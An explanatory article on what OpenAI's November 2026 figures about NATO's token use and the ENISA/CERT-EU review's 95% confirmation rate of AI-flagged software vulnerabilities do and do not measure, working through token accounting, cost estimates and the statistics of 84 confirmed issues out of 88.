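# NATO's OpenAI token use and the 95% maintainer confirmation rate: what the November 2026 figures measure

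## What OpenAI announced and how it was reported

On 17 November 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, published an account of how NATO, the European Union's cybersecurity agency and several national governments use its AI models to defend computer networks. The press reported two figures from it, that NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens a month in this work and that software maintainers had confirmed 95% of the 88 AI-flagged issues they assessed. The 95% comes from a review by two EU bodies, which used models from several developers, and no outlet reported that NATO took part. Several outlets printed the figures a few lines apart, so it is easy to misread the 95% as the accuracy of what NATO's tokens produced.

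### Terms

A token is the unit of text that an AI model reads and writes, often a piece of a word. For example, a model might split "maintainer" into "maintain" and "er". AI companies measure the use of their models in tokens, so OpenAI can report NATO's use as a number of tokens.

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use to do harm, such as a mistake in a web server that lets strangers read private files. Other flaws, such as a button in the wrong colour, are ordinary bugs. The maintainer is the person or team responsible for a piece of software, including judging reports about it and releasing fixes. A commercial product's maintainer is usually its manufacturer. For example, the network equipment company MikroTik maintains RouterOS, the operating system on its devices. Open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, may be maintained by a few volunteers.

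A raw finding is anything an AI system flags, before any checking. A report is a finding that someone has sent to a maintainer, usually after some filtering. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft began with thousands of raw findings and ended with 99 checked reports for six open-source projects.

An invented example illustrates the remaining terms. Suppose a program contains 40 vulnerabilities. A team searches it with an AI model, gets 300 raw findings, discards most of them and sends the maintainer 20 reports. The maintainer assesses all 20 and judges that 19 describe genuine vulnerabilities, each a different one. The confirmation rate is the share of assessed reports that maintainers judge to be genuine, here 19 out of 20, or 95%. The other report is a false positive, meaning a flagged issue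 that is not real. The detection rate is the share of the program's vulnerabilities that the search finds, here 19 out of 40, or 47.5%.

If the same program had contained 400 vulnerabilities, the confirmation rate would still be 95%, but the detection rate would have fallen below 5%. The team could also have raised its confirmation rate without better AI by holding back its more doubtful reports. Anyone with the maintainer's answers can calculate a confirmation rate, but calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many vulnerabilities there were to find, and nobody knows that for software in everyday use.

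### Daybreak and the agencies

Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for giving vetted defenders access to its cybersecurity models. Zorz (2026) explains in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* that the work must also be authorised, and that typical examples are reviewing code, following up suspicious activity and testing fixes. The restriction makes sense because a model that finds flaws for a defender could also find them for an attacker.

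OpenAI's programme page, *Daybreak*, describes a package of the company's most capable models, its coding agent Codex, and Codex Security, a tool for investigating and repairing vulnerabilities. It lists six stages of defensive work, from making an inventory of systems to proving that a repair holds, and discovery is only one of them. OpenAI is also offering defenders $1 billion in credits to spend on the programme. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* adds more than 35 products and services from partner firms and a pilot involving MS-ISAC, which supplies threat intelligence and emergency help to thousands of American public bodies. Daybreak is therefore a line of business as well as a security measure, which matters when interpreting OpenAI's figures because the company is promoting the programme they come from.

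NATO is a military alliance of 32 states. Its Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) gives NATO's core institutions their access to OpenAI's models. On the day OpenAI published its post, the agency's general manager, Dylan Browne, opened the NCIA's NATO Edge conference in İzmir, Türkiye. According to EconoTimes' *NATO Agency Chief Urges Faster Military Technology Adoption* (2026), he told the audience that NATO leaders had agreed to adopt advanced AI models and that the NCIA planned €2.7 billion of business opportunities over two years in fields including AI and cybersecurity.

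The European Union is a separate organisation, though most of its members also belong to NATO. ENISA is its cybersecurity agency, and CERT-EU is the cybersecurity service for the EU's own institutions, bodies and agencies. Both had been working on the consequences of AI for some time before November. In a July paper, ENISA (2026) reported that organisations it had consulted worried, among other things, that attackers might have working exploits before fixes came out and that open-source maintainers might be overwhelmed by vulnerability reports. CERT-EU had a more immediate reason to look for flaws. Its *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* ranks attacks through vulnerabilities in internet-facing software as the most damaging way into EU bodies' systems, for the second year running. CERT-EU had already built and tested an AI system for penetration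 testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses.

### The post of 17 November

OpenAI had sought to work with these institutions for months. In March 2026 it was considering supplying AI to NATO's unclassified networks, according to Techzine's *After Pentagon deal OpenAI sets its sights on NATO*. Chief executive Sam Altman had at first given the impression that the talks covered all of NATO's systems, and a spokesperson corrected him. In May the company offered the EU access to its cybersecurity model and contacted ENISA, Croft reported for the news site Cyber Daily. In September, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Gives Ukraine Daybreak AI Tools to Defend Critical Infrastructure* that Ukraine was getting Daybreak to find vulnerabilities and test patches.

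Much of what OpenAI described in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* was already under way when the post appeared on 17 November. The post has one part on NATO and another on allied governments. In the first, OpenAI says it works with the NCIA to provide access to "advanced cybersecurity models" and puts usage at "up to 300 billion raw input and output tokens per month". Input is whatever NATO's staff and systems send to the models, which may include long stretches of code or network records, and output is what the models send back.

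Browne also mentions tokens in the post, in a passage that Zorz quotes at length. He expects the agency to learn about "token consumption, usage patterns and the underlying economics of AI models" from wider use, which he expects will help it control costs, compare competing products and decide what to buy. Browne, who heads the agency that arranges the access, thus treats the token count as a matter for budgeting and procurement and does not present it as a measure of how much safer NATO's networks have become.

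The results in the post come from ENISA, CERT-EU and CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team, rather than from NATO. ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions run, and CERT Polska used them to help find six in RouterOS. Fixes have followed in both cases. OpenAI also cited a joint report that ENISA and CERT-EU issued in November on checks of 27 software projects with advanced models, which is the source of the 95% figure. EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) gives the fullest summary of this part of the post and says OpenAI took the results to show the value of combining AI tools with human expertise.

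Besides NATO and ENISA, four governments have access. In France, the user is ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency. OpenAI has also provided models to national agencies in Germany and Poland. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation uses Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure against persistent cyberattacks. The press accounts give a usage figure only for NATO, so its 300 billion tokens a month cannot be compared with what the other agencies use.

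OpenAI also supported Crossed Swords 2026, an exercise run in Tallinn from 2 to 6 November by the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a research and training institution. *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026) reports that more than 250 people from over 40 countries took part. In a new part of the training, participants used Daybreak to build, deploy and evaluate AI agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with some independence. Participants worked alongside the agents, and the organisers emphasised human oversight.

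The exercise fits a little awkwardly under a heading about defence. *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026), published two weeks before OpenAI's post, described it as training for offensive cyber operations. Defenders commonly practise by playing the attacker, and an exercise with permission to attack its own targets is authorised work in the ordinary sense. But the November announcement uses "cyber defence" to cover activities as different as repairing a router's software and rehearsing an attack.

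### How the figures travelled

Help Net Security, a trade news site, published Zorz's article at 08:33 UTC on the day of the announcement. Zorz gives the token count in a paragraph about the NCIA and, further down, attributes the 95% confirmation rate to the review by ENISA and CERT-EU, noting that the review used several companies' models.

Help Net Security put both figures into one sentence in the page's description, the short summary that a website supplies for search engines and social networks to show beneath a headline. The sentence begins with NATO's AI cyber defence work and its 300 billion OpenAI tokens, then continues "and maintainers confirmed 95% of AI-flagged issues they assessed". It does not mention ENISA or CERT-EU. Anyone who saw only this preview would naturally conclude that NATO's work had flagged the issues and that OpenAI's models had done all the flagging. Both conclusions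 are wrong, and the article itself corrects them.

Smaller changes in wording altered the token figure. Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026) has "up to" in its browser title and first sentence, but not in the headline on the page. *OpenAI, siber güvenlik modellerini NATO'nun erişimine sunacak*, from the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, also omits "up to", reporting that traffic between NATO and the models reaches 300 billion tokens a month.

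OpenAI wrote that NATO "has used up to" 300 billion tokens a month, a maximum that NATO may have reached only once. The headline "NATO uses 300 billion tokens a month" leaves out "up to" and implies regular use at that level. A reader could reasonably calculate an annual total of 3.6 trillion tokens from the headline, but OpenAI's sentence doesn't support that figure.

Fox and Lion also shortened the description of the 95% figure, reporting that maintainers confirmed 95% of 88 potential issues. Zorz and EconoTimes described the 88 as the issues that maintainers assessed. The shorter wording could suggest that the AI tools flagged only 88 potential issues in total, while the longer wording allows for others that maintainers had not yet assessed.

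EconoTimes was the most careful of the outlets that carried both numbers. It noted that OpenAI had not specified the period the usage figure covers. It also noted that the 95% confirmation rate applies to all the models in the review together, and that OpenAI had given no separate rate for its own. Without that rate, a buyer cannot use the 95% to compare OpenAI's models with anyone else's.

Much of the general coverage led with NATO's relationship with OpenAI and left the numbers out of its headlines. Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, led with the access and the exercise. Euronews described OpenAI as helping NATO fight cyberattacks in *OpenAI ayuda a la OTAN a combatir los ciberataques* (2026). In Norway, ABC Nyheter's wire story *Nato samarbeider med OpenAI om datasikkerhet* (2026) introduced the cooperation as still to come. Anadolu Ajansı's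 headline also uses the future tense, although its story reports NATO's existing use.

By 2 December, coverage had turned to NATO's cyberdefense spending. The summary of *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says* (DiMolfetta and Konkel, 2026) describes NATO as using AI to look for weaknesses in its own systems. This is more specific than OpenAI's phrase about helping to protect Allied networks, but the summary does not name the models involved.

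The table sets out where each figure comes from.

| Figure | Who produced it | Who published it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 300 billion tokens a month | OpenAI, about NATO's use of its models | OpenAI, in its post of 17 November 2026 | The most input and output tokens that NATO used in a month, over an unstated period |
| 95% of 88 issues | ENISA and CERT-EU, from the verdicts of software maintainers | ENISA and CERT-EU, in a joint report of November 2026; OpenAI repeated it on 17 November | The share of AI-flagged issues that maintainers judged genuine, out of those they assessed, for models from several developers together |

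## NATO's 300 billion tokens a month

The token figure comes from one sentence in OpenAI's post, which puts NATO's use at "up to 300 billion raw input and output tokens per month". Over a 30-day month, 300 billion tokens is 10 billion a day, or about 116,000 a second. How much work that represents depends on what OpenAI counted, which the post barely explains.

### What OpenAI counted

"Up to" gives only a maximum, so OpenAI's sentence is compatible with almost any monthly average below 300 billion tokens. If NATO used 300 billion tokens in October and 20 billion in each of the five months before, the average would be about 67 billion. The sentence would also be true if NATO had used 290 billion in each of those five months.

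The count covers both input and output, and in security work the input is likely to be far larger. A model reviewing a program may read tens of thousands of lines and answer in a paragraph, and a model investigating suspicious activity may read a day of network records and report only that it found nothing wrong. If output made up 1% of NATO's total, for example, the models wrote 3 billion tokens in the peak month and read 297 billion.

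OpenAI does not define "raw" in the sentence about NATO. Its help page on pricing divides usage into input, cached input and output. Cached input is text that the model has processed recently, usually because it appeared at the start of an earlier request. OpenAI charges less for it because its computers can reuse some of the earlier work. The sentence about NATO does not list cached text separately. "Raw" most likely means before any adjustment, so a passage that NATO sent to the model fifty times counts fifty times, even if OpenAI billed most of those readings at the lower rate. This is an inference from the wording and from how OpenAI meters usage. If OpenAI left out cached text, NATO's models processed more than 300 billion tokens, possibly many times more, but "raw" would be a strange word for a total that excludes some of the text.

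The post also ties the count to "this work", meaning the access the NCIA arranges for NATO's core institutions. The national agencies in France, Germany and Poland have their own access, so their tokens are presumably not in the total. It is unclear whether the total includes tokens from the Crossed Swords exercise, because a separate research and training centre ran it and OpenAI doesn't say where it counted them.

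The 300 billion tokens a month also may not cover all of NATO's use of AI in cyber defence. InternetUA's *НАТО залучає OpenAI та Microsoft на тлі кіберзагроз* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a report by the Turkish outlet Harici, names Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and ESET among the other companies working with NATO on digital security. Any AI that NATO uses through them would be in addition to the 300 billion tokens.

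OpenAI doesn't name the models or say how many people used them. If 10,000 staff shared the 10 billion tokens a day, each would use a million, which one person could reach with a single very long document and a few questions about it. With only 100 specialists, it would be 100 million each, more than anyone could read in a day, so most of the work would have to be automatic.

The post also does not break down NATO's tokens by the kinds of work that Daybreak covers. If much of the total came from automatic checks of network logs, the count would rise and fall with traffic on NATO's networks, regardless of what the models found.

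### Why agents use so many tokens

An AI agent works in steps, taking an action such as opening a file, reading the result and deciding what to do next. The underlying model generally keeps no memory between requests, so the agent's software resends the history at each step, including the code or logs the model has already read and its own earlier notes. The token count therefore grows much faster than the amount of new text.

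For example, suppose an agent starts with 100,000 tokens of code and takes 50 steps. At each step it writes 500 tokens and gets back 1,500 tokens of new material, so the history grows by 2,000. The model reads 100,000 tokens at the first step, 102,000 at the second and 198,000 at the fiftieth. In total it reads 7.45 million tokens and writes 25,000. The history is 200,000 tokens long at the end, so the raw count of tokens read and written is about 37 times the length of the text.

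On these invented numbers, 300 billion tokens would cover about 40,000 such tasks a month, or about 1,300 a day. The text involved would come to about 8 billion tokens, or less if several agents read the same code.

Real agents vary widely. The ratio rises with longer tasks and falls when software summarises or trims the history. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which adds to the output. Individual requests can be very large too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a maximum input of 922,000 tokens for the company's previous flagship model. At that size, NATO would reach 300 billion tokens in a month with about 325,000 requests, or one every eight seconds.

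Two teams could therefore do the same review with the same model and report very different token counts. A high count may come from a thorough search or from an agent that keeps rereading a file it doesn't need.

### What the month might have cost

OpenAI prices tokens by the million, so the peak month of 300 billion tokens would cost $300,000 at a blended price of $1 per million tokens, or $3 million at $10. The blended price is the average price of fresh input, cached input and output tokens, weighted by how many of each NATO used.

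The cost of 300 billion tokens depends heavily on the mix of input, cached input and output, because their prices differ so much. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) lists $8 per million tokens of input, $0.40 for cached input and $40 for output. At those prices, a month's tokens would cost $12 million if they were all output and $120,000 if they were all cached input. Neither could happen in practice, since a model has to read some new input and produce some output, but the hundredfold gap shows that the token count alone is a poor guide to cost.

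GPT-6.2 Astra is probably the wrong model to use for the estimate. OpenAI released it on 17 November, the day of the post about NATO, so earlier models almost certainly processed the tokens counted in the post. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the previous flagship at $10 for input, $1 for cached input and $50 for output. The smaller GPT-6 Sol costs a fifth as much in each category, according to the help page's September list. These prices are for general-purpose models, and OpenAI may charge a different price for the versions it gives to vetted defenders.

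The table applies these prices to 300 billion tokens for three illustrative mixes.

| Fresh input / cached input / output | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 0% / 10% | $840,000 | $4.2 million | $3.36 million |
| 45% / 50% / 5% | $450,000 | $2.25 million | $1.74 million |
| 9% / 90% / 1% | $138,000 | $690,000 | $444,000 |

For GPT-6 Astra, the bottom row is 0.09 × $10 + 0.90 × $1 + 0.01 × $50 = $2.30 per million tokens, or $690,000 for the month.

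The highest total in the table is about 30 times the lowest. The bottom row looks the most realistic if agents did most of the work. In the 50-step example above, about 97% of the tokens would be cached input if all repeated input were read from the cache. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, a month of such tasks would then cost about $420,000.

In its advice on collective cyber defence, OpenAI recommends using capable, lower-cost models for broad coverage and keeping frontier models for the hardest problems. If NATO followed that advice, it used models cheaper than the flagship for much of its token volume.

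Request length and batch processing could also change the total. According to TrustList, a GPT-6.2 Astra request with more than 272,000 input tokens costs twice the standard rate for input and cache, and 1.5 times the standard rate for output. If every request were that long, the bottom-row figure for that model would rise from $444,000 to $828,000. Batch processing, for work that can wait, costs half the standard rate and would reduce the $444,000 to $222,000.

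Storing text in the cache also costs money, at $12.50 per million tokens on GPT-6 Astra. If NATO paid that instead of the ordinary input price for all its fresh text, the $690,000 estimate would rise by about a tenth. *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) shows Amazon and Microsoft selling the model at OpenAI's own price, but charging 10% more for versions tied to a US region. NATO could pay a similar premium if it needs its data to stay in a particular place.

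The table uses list prices, and NATO's actual bill could be much smaller. The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for US federal agencies, has announced a 50% discount on OpenAI's models with billing by consumption. It expected the 27-month agreement to take effect on 1 October 2026. NATO isn't a US agency, but a discount of that size would halve every figure in the table. Neither OpenAI nor NATO has published the actual price, and OpenAI hasn't said whether it gave NATO any Daybreak credits.

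Even the largest amount in the table, $4.2 million for the peak month, would be small compared with NATO's cyber defence budget. InternetUA reports that annual spending has risen from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, consistent with the tenfold increase that DiMolfetta and Konkel reported on 2 December. "Hundreds of millions" means at least $200 million, so the peak month would be at most about 2% of annual spending.

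### How NATO's use compares with others'

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. NATO's 10 billion tokens a day would cost $23,000 at GPT-6 Astra's prices with 90% of the tokens cached, as much as about ten such researchers use. With no caching and 10% of tokens as output, the daily cost would be $140,000, as much as 58 researchers use. At GPT-6 Sol's prices with heavy caching, it would equal the use of two researchers.

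This comparison is rough because OpenAI's researchers can use unreleased models, and the list-price value of their usage depends on their own mix of tokens. But even at the high end, the core institutions of a 32-state alliance would be using about as much AI in their busiest month as a few dozen OpenAI researchers. This fits OpenAI's description of NATO's use as "early".

NATO's volume is also small compared with OpenAI's total traffic. At its developer conference in October 2025, OpenAI said that its API, which lets other organisations' software use its models, was processing 6 billion tokens a minute. At that rate, the API would process NATO's monthly 300 billion tokens in 50 minutes. The API figure is a year old and leaves out what people type into ChatGPT, so NATO's share of OpenAI's current traffic is probably smaller than this comparison suggests.

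Neither comparison shows whether 300 billion tokens is a lot for defending networks like NATO's. To judge that, one would want to know how many tokens another large organisation's security teams use, counted the same way and relative to the size of the networks they protect. OpenAI's post gives no such figure for any of the other agencies it names.

### What the NCIA wants to learn from usage

Browne says that token data will help the NCIA control costs and choose products in the future. In the statement that Zorz quotes, he expects the agency's understanding to deepen as more of NATO adopts the models, which suggests that the agency is still learning what a given piece of work should cost.

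Other public bodies face the same problem. CDO Magazine's *US Treasury Department Seeks Industry Input on Token-Based AI Contracting Model* (2026) describes a plan for the Treasury to contract directly with AI developers and buy access by the token instead of making a one-time purchase of fixed tools. A buyer on those terms needs to know its heaviest month, much as a factory needs to know its peak electricity demand. "Up to 300 billion" would be useful in negotiating such a contract, though it is a poor guide to a typical month.

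Browne's interest in competing products also fits his agency's role as a large buyer. EconoTimes reported that at the NATO Edge conference he invited suppliers from all 32 member states to propose secure technology that works across the alliance, and urged them to deliver on time and within budget.

But token counts alone would be a bad way to choose between those suppliers. Developers divide text into tokens differently, so the same file may be 100,000 tokens for one company's model and 120,000 for another's. Token use also differs between models from the same company. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. If that holds for NATO's work, the agency could switch models and get more done while using fewer tokens.

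NATO's spending could fall by more or less than its token count, depending on its mix of fresh input, cached input and output. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI cut the price of fresh input and output by 20% and cached input by 60%. In the table, the top row falls by 20% and the bottom row by 36%. The new models also have stricter safeguards against misuse. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026), OpenAI warned that these might affect some vulnerability research and security testing. Vetted users may have different limits, but a drop in NATO's usage after November could come from better models, stricter safeguards or less demand, and it would be impossible to tell which from the monthly total.

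A procurement team would learn more from the cost of each completed task, such as an alert investigated or a fix tested, than from a token count. NATO's usage records can supply the cost, but the agency would also need a record of which tasks were completed and whether the results were correct.

### Whether NATO has published results

OpenAI gives no number of flaws found or attacks stopped by NATO, and the 95% confirmation rate did not come from NATO's use. OpenAI comes closest to describing a result when it writes that NATO's early use "shows how capable cyber defenders can put frontier models to work". According to EconoTimes, it also said that the work helps build expertise among the multinational teams protecting allied networks. These statements are about adoption and skills. Fox and Lion reported that Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, said Daybreak gives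 defenders better tools to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them, which describes the programme's aim rather than a result.

NATO doesn't appear to have published results of its own either. On 18 November, the day after OpenAI's post, member states and industry leaders met at NATO headquarters for the annual Cyber Defence Conference. According to NATO's summary (2026), they discussed how digital systems support collective defence and why those systems must keep running when needed most. The summary includes no results from the OpenAI work.

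In early December, InternetUA relayed a warning from Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, NATO's assistant secretary general for cyber and digital transformation. He said AI could shorten the time between discovering a vulnerability and exploiting it from years to hours or even minutes. That risk is a reason for NATO to want these tools, but it doesn't show how well they have worked so far.

The lack of published results is weak evidence that the work has failed, because NATO has good reasons not to disclose weaknesses in its own networks. If a model found a badly configured server at a NATO command, for example, staff could fix it quickly, and announcing it would mainly help attackers looking for similar mistakes.

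A flaw in a product that other organisations also use is different, because they need to know about it to protect themselves. Such a flaw normally gets a CVE, a public identifier for one disclosed vulnerability. The NCIA reportedly gained the authority to assign CVEs in August 2026, which would let it assign them to vulnerabilities within its remit without asking another body. Outsiders could count any that it publishes. But a CVE record doesn't have to say which tool found the flaw, so outsiders could connect a vulnerability to the 300 billion tokens only if the NCIA also credited OpenAI's models.

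## The 95% confirmation rate in the ENISA and CERT-EU review

Unlike the token count, the 95% confirmation rate is a result. It originated in the joint report by ENISA and CERT-EU, but the circulating figures come from OpenAI's post and press accounts of it. OpenAI's models were among those reviewed, so most readers got the number from one of the companies whose models were tested. They also got it without most of the method behind it, though the source is no reason to doubt the number.

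### How the review worked

The agencies checked 27 software projects with advanced models from several developers. The tools included the OpenAI models available through Daybreak and the Codex security plug-in, an add-on for the company's coding agent, according to EconoTimes. Maintainers assessed 88 potential issues and confirmed 95% of them. Fox and Lion, citing the news site The Defiant, reported that the review tested source code and not live applications.

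In source code testing, a model reads a program's text and looks for mistakes, while testing a live application means running it and sending it inputs to see whether it misbehaves. A model that reads source code can find flaws that ordinary use would never trigger. It can also flag a line that looks dangerous but is harmless because another part of the program blocks the bad input first. Maintainers are well placed to catch these false alarms.

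If The Defiant is right, the review also differed from CERT-EU's earlier AI system for penetration testing, which normally targets running software. CERT-EU published a post on AI and vulnerability discovery in April 2026, according to a Council of the EU document, seven months before the joint report. The post cited a Google estimate that the mean time to exploit a newly disclosed vulnerability had fallen to minus seven days, meaning that attackers typically exploit vulnerabilities before a patch exists. This is a good argument for searching the code first, because defenders who wait for a public warning are, on average, too late.

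None of the press accounts explains how the agencies chose the 27 projects. They may have picked software that EU institutions depend on, projects whose maintainers had agreed to take part, or code they already suspected was weak. The choice matters because a confirmation rate depends on both how many flaws the code contains and how good the model is.

A confirmation rate from one set of projects doesn't carry over automatically to another, because it depends on how common flaws are in the code as well as on how good the model is. Suppose a model flags 90% of flawed functions (small, self-contained pieces of a program) and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. In a neglected program with 10,000 functions, 200 of them flawed, it would flag 180 flawed functions and 98 sound ones, so 65% of its findings would be genuine. In a well-kept program of the same size with only 20 flawed functions, the same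 model would flag 18 flawed functions and about 100 sound ones, so only 15% would be genuine. Checking the findings before reporting them would narrow this gap but not necessarily close it.

### Which models the agencies could use

Zorz describes the tools as several frontier models, "OpenAI's among them", and the press accounts name no other developer. Reporting on ENISA's access to models suggests who some of the other developers may be.

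The obvious one is Anthropic, the American rival of OpenAI that makes the Claude models. Its Mythos models are known for their ability to find and exploit software flaws, and Anthropic has released them only to approved organisations. The EU spent much of 2026 trying to get access. OpenAI moved faster. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported on the company's offer while the EU still lacked Mythos. In the same article, Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, played down the danger of going without Mythos, saying companies were already patching their own vulnerabilities successfully with less sophisticated models.

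Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* reported that ENISA was joining Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets partners use Mythos to look for flaws. Access came later than the headline implied. Techzine later explained that Mythos 5 remained open only to approved American organisations after restrictions on Anthropic's newest models ended on 30 June. In September, the AFP story *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), in The New Indian Express, reported that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) put the wait at three months.

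Even then ENISA's access was partial, as a European Commission spokesperson told reporters that the agency did not have the newer Mythos 5.1. TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* noted that neither the Commission nor Anthropic had said which configuration of the model ENISA was testing, and that different versions can produce different results. The same applies to any model in the joint review, because a version with strict safeguards might refuse some security work that one with looser safeguards would complete.

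By the autumn, ENISA had flagship models from at least two developers, which fits the description of the review but doesn't prove that Mythos 5 was used in it. Maintainers need time to assess reports, so much of the searching for a review published in November may have happened before ENISA got Mythos 5 in September. The review may also have used models from other developers. Ofonagoro (2026), in *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in October that EU agencies were evaluating Chinese models on secure infrastructure. Anyone can download open-weight models and run them on their own machines, so an agency can use them without sending code to a foreign company or waiting for its permission.

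EU officials worry about depending on foreign developers. The Council of the EU document says that existing models, including open ones, can already strengthen the EU's cyber resilience, but that frontier capabilities are mainly developed outside the EU. Techzine reported that the Commission and ENISA are working on a European blueprint for access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. The platform could make a future review easier to interpret if the agencies used it to run every model on the same code under the same conditions and published each model's results separately.

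### What 84 out of 88 can support

A rate that rounds to 95% must mean that 84 of the 88 assessed issues were confirmed and 4 were not, since 83 would be 94.3% and 85 would be 96.6%. Two more rejections would have lowered the rate to 93%.

A number this small leaves room for luck. If the same process produced another 88 reports, maintainers might reject one of them or eight. Statisticians express this with a confidence interval, the range of underlying rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a good choice for rates close to 100%. Its limits are

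(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate (84/88), n is the number of assessed issues (88) and z is 1.96 for the usual 95% level of confidence. The centre works out at 93.6% and the margin at 4.7 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 89% to 98%. (That the level of confidence and the confirmation rate are both 95% is a coincidence.) The simpler formula in most introductory textbooks would give 91% to 99.8%, but it behaves badly near the extremes. Had maintainers confirmed all 88, for example, it would have given a range of exactly 100% to 100%, as if no future report could ever be wrong.

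The interval rules out a mediocre process if the 88 issues are typical of what the process produces. It is too wide to rank good processes, so another team whose maintainers confirmed 79 of 88 reports (90%) would not be clearly worse.

The calculation also treats the 88 verdicts as independent, which they probably aren't. They came from at most 27 projects, an average of at least three per project, and issues within a project share code and usually a judge. A strict maintainer may reject several reports for the same reason. If all four rejections came from one project, the combined confirmation rate for the other projects would be 100%.

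Clustering can also inflate the confirmation rate. Suppose one project omitted the same safety check in 40 places and its maintainers confirmed all 40. Those confirmations are closer to one discovery than to 40, and without them the rate would be 44 out of 48, or 92%. If clustering left the 88 verdicts with only as much information as 44 independent ones, the Wilson interval would widen to about 85% to 99%. Counts of assessed and confirmed issues for each project would show how much to widen it, but the press accounts give only the total.

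### Filtering before the maintainers

The interval accounts for chance variation but not for how issues reached the maintainers, which could matter far more.

Most teams filter findings before passing them on, as GitHub and Microsoft did in the pilot that Wolf and Cochran described. Teams usually remove duplicates, check whether a supposed flaw is reachable and drop anything that looks wrong. The press accounts of the European review don't report how many raw findings the models produced, or whether ENISA and CERT-EU staff, the models or both selected which ones to pass on.

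An invented example shows how much this leaves open. Three teams each end up with 84 confirmations out of 88 assessed reports.

| | Raw findings | Reports sent | Assessed | Confirmed | Confirmation rate | Confirmed so far, as a share of raw findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 100 | 88 | 88 | 84 | 95% | 84% |
| Team B | 3,000 | 88 | 88 | 84 | 95% | 2.8% |
| Team C | 3,000 | 400 | 88 | 84 | 95% | 2.8% |

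Team A removes 12 duplicates and sends the rest. Its model does nearly all the work, so a buyer could use the output almost unchanged. Team B's specialists spend weeks sorting 3,000 findings to select 88. The 95% rate would badly mislead someone who bought Team B's model without hiring the specialists, because they would get a large set of mostly unchecked findings.

The last column understates how many raw findings were real, because filtering also removes genuine ones. Some of these are duplicates and harmless to lose, but others are real flaws that looked doubtful, which then stay in the software. Team B could have discarded 50 genuine vulnerabilities along with the false ones without changing its confirmation rate.

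A comparison by the security vendor Echo shows how much filtering can reduce the number of findings. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Echo ran three models on three widely used open-source projects and got 446 findings. After Echo removed repeats, false positives, behaviour already described in the documentation and flaws that nobody could reach, 121 distinct potential issues remained, or 27% of the total. The other 73% is not an error rate, because many of the removed findings may have been accurate repeats.

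ENISA and CERT-EU probably filtered their findings before reporting them, since sending maintainers raw output would have been inconsiderate and ENISA had already recorded concerns about overloading maintainers. It is harder to guess how much human work the filtering took. TNW described ENISA as not a large organisation, which limits how many findings its staff could have checked by hand, but a second AI model can do some of the checking.

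### Reports still waiting for a verdict

The press accounts don't give the number of reports that maintainers had received but not yet judged at the time of the joint report. If there were many, the 95% is provisional and could change substantially as maintainers judge the rest.

Suppose the agencies had sent 120 reports and 32 were still unassessed. If maintainers rejected all 32, the rate would fall to 84 out of 120, or 70%. If they confirmed all 32, it would rise to 97%. Team C in the table has 312 unassessed reports, so its final rate could be anywhere from 21% to 99%. Neither extreme is likely, but without the number of unassessed reports, nobody can say how far the review's final rate could differ from 95%.

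The early verdicts may overstate the rate if maintainers deal first with the clearest and most alarming reports. They could also understate it if maintainers can dismiss nonsense in minutes but need days to confirm a subtle flaw, because rejections would then come in first and the rate would climb as the queue cleared. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, wrote in the slides for his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that each report takes hours to days to assess and that better reports take longer.

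Large programmes can have a large backlog of findings without a public record. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings through Project Glasswing, but only 126 had led to published CVEs. Many of the rest may be duplicates, minor problems or real flaws whose maintainers haven't finished with them, so the gap doesn't show that they were false. The same is true of any findings outside the 88 in the European review.

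### What "genuine" covers

Zorz wrote that maintainers confirmed the issues "as real", and EconoTimes wrote that they confirmed them "as genuine". Both called them potential issues or problems. A maintainer who calls an issue "real" or "genuine" could mean that the code contains the mistake, that an attacker could use it to do harm, or that it deserves a security fix and a CVE.

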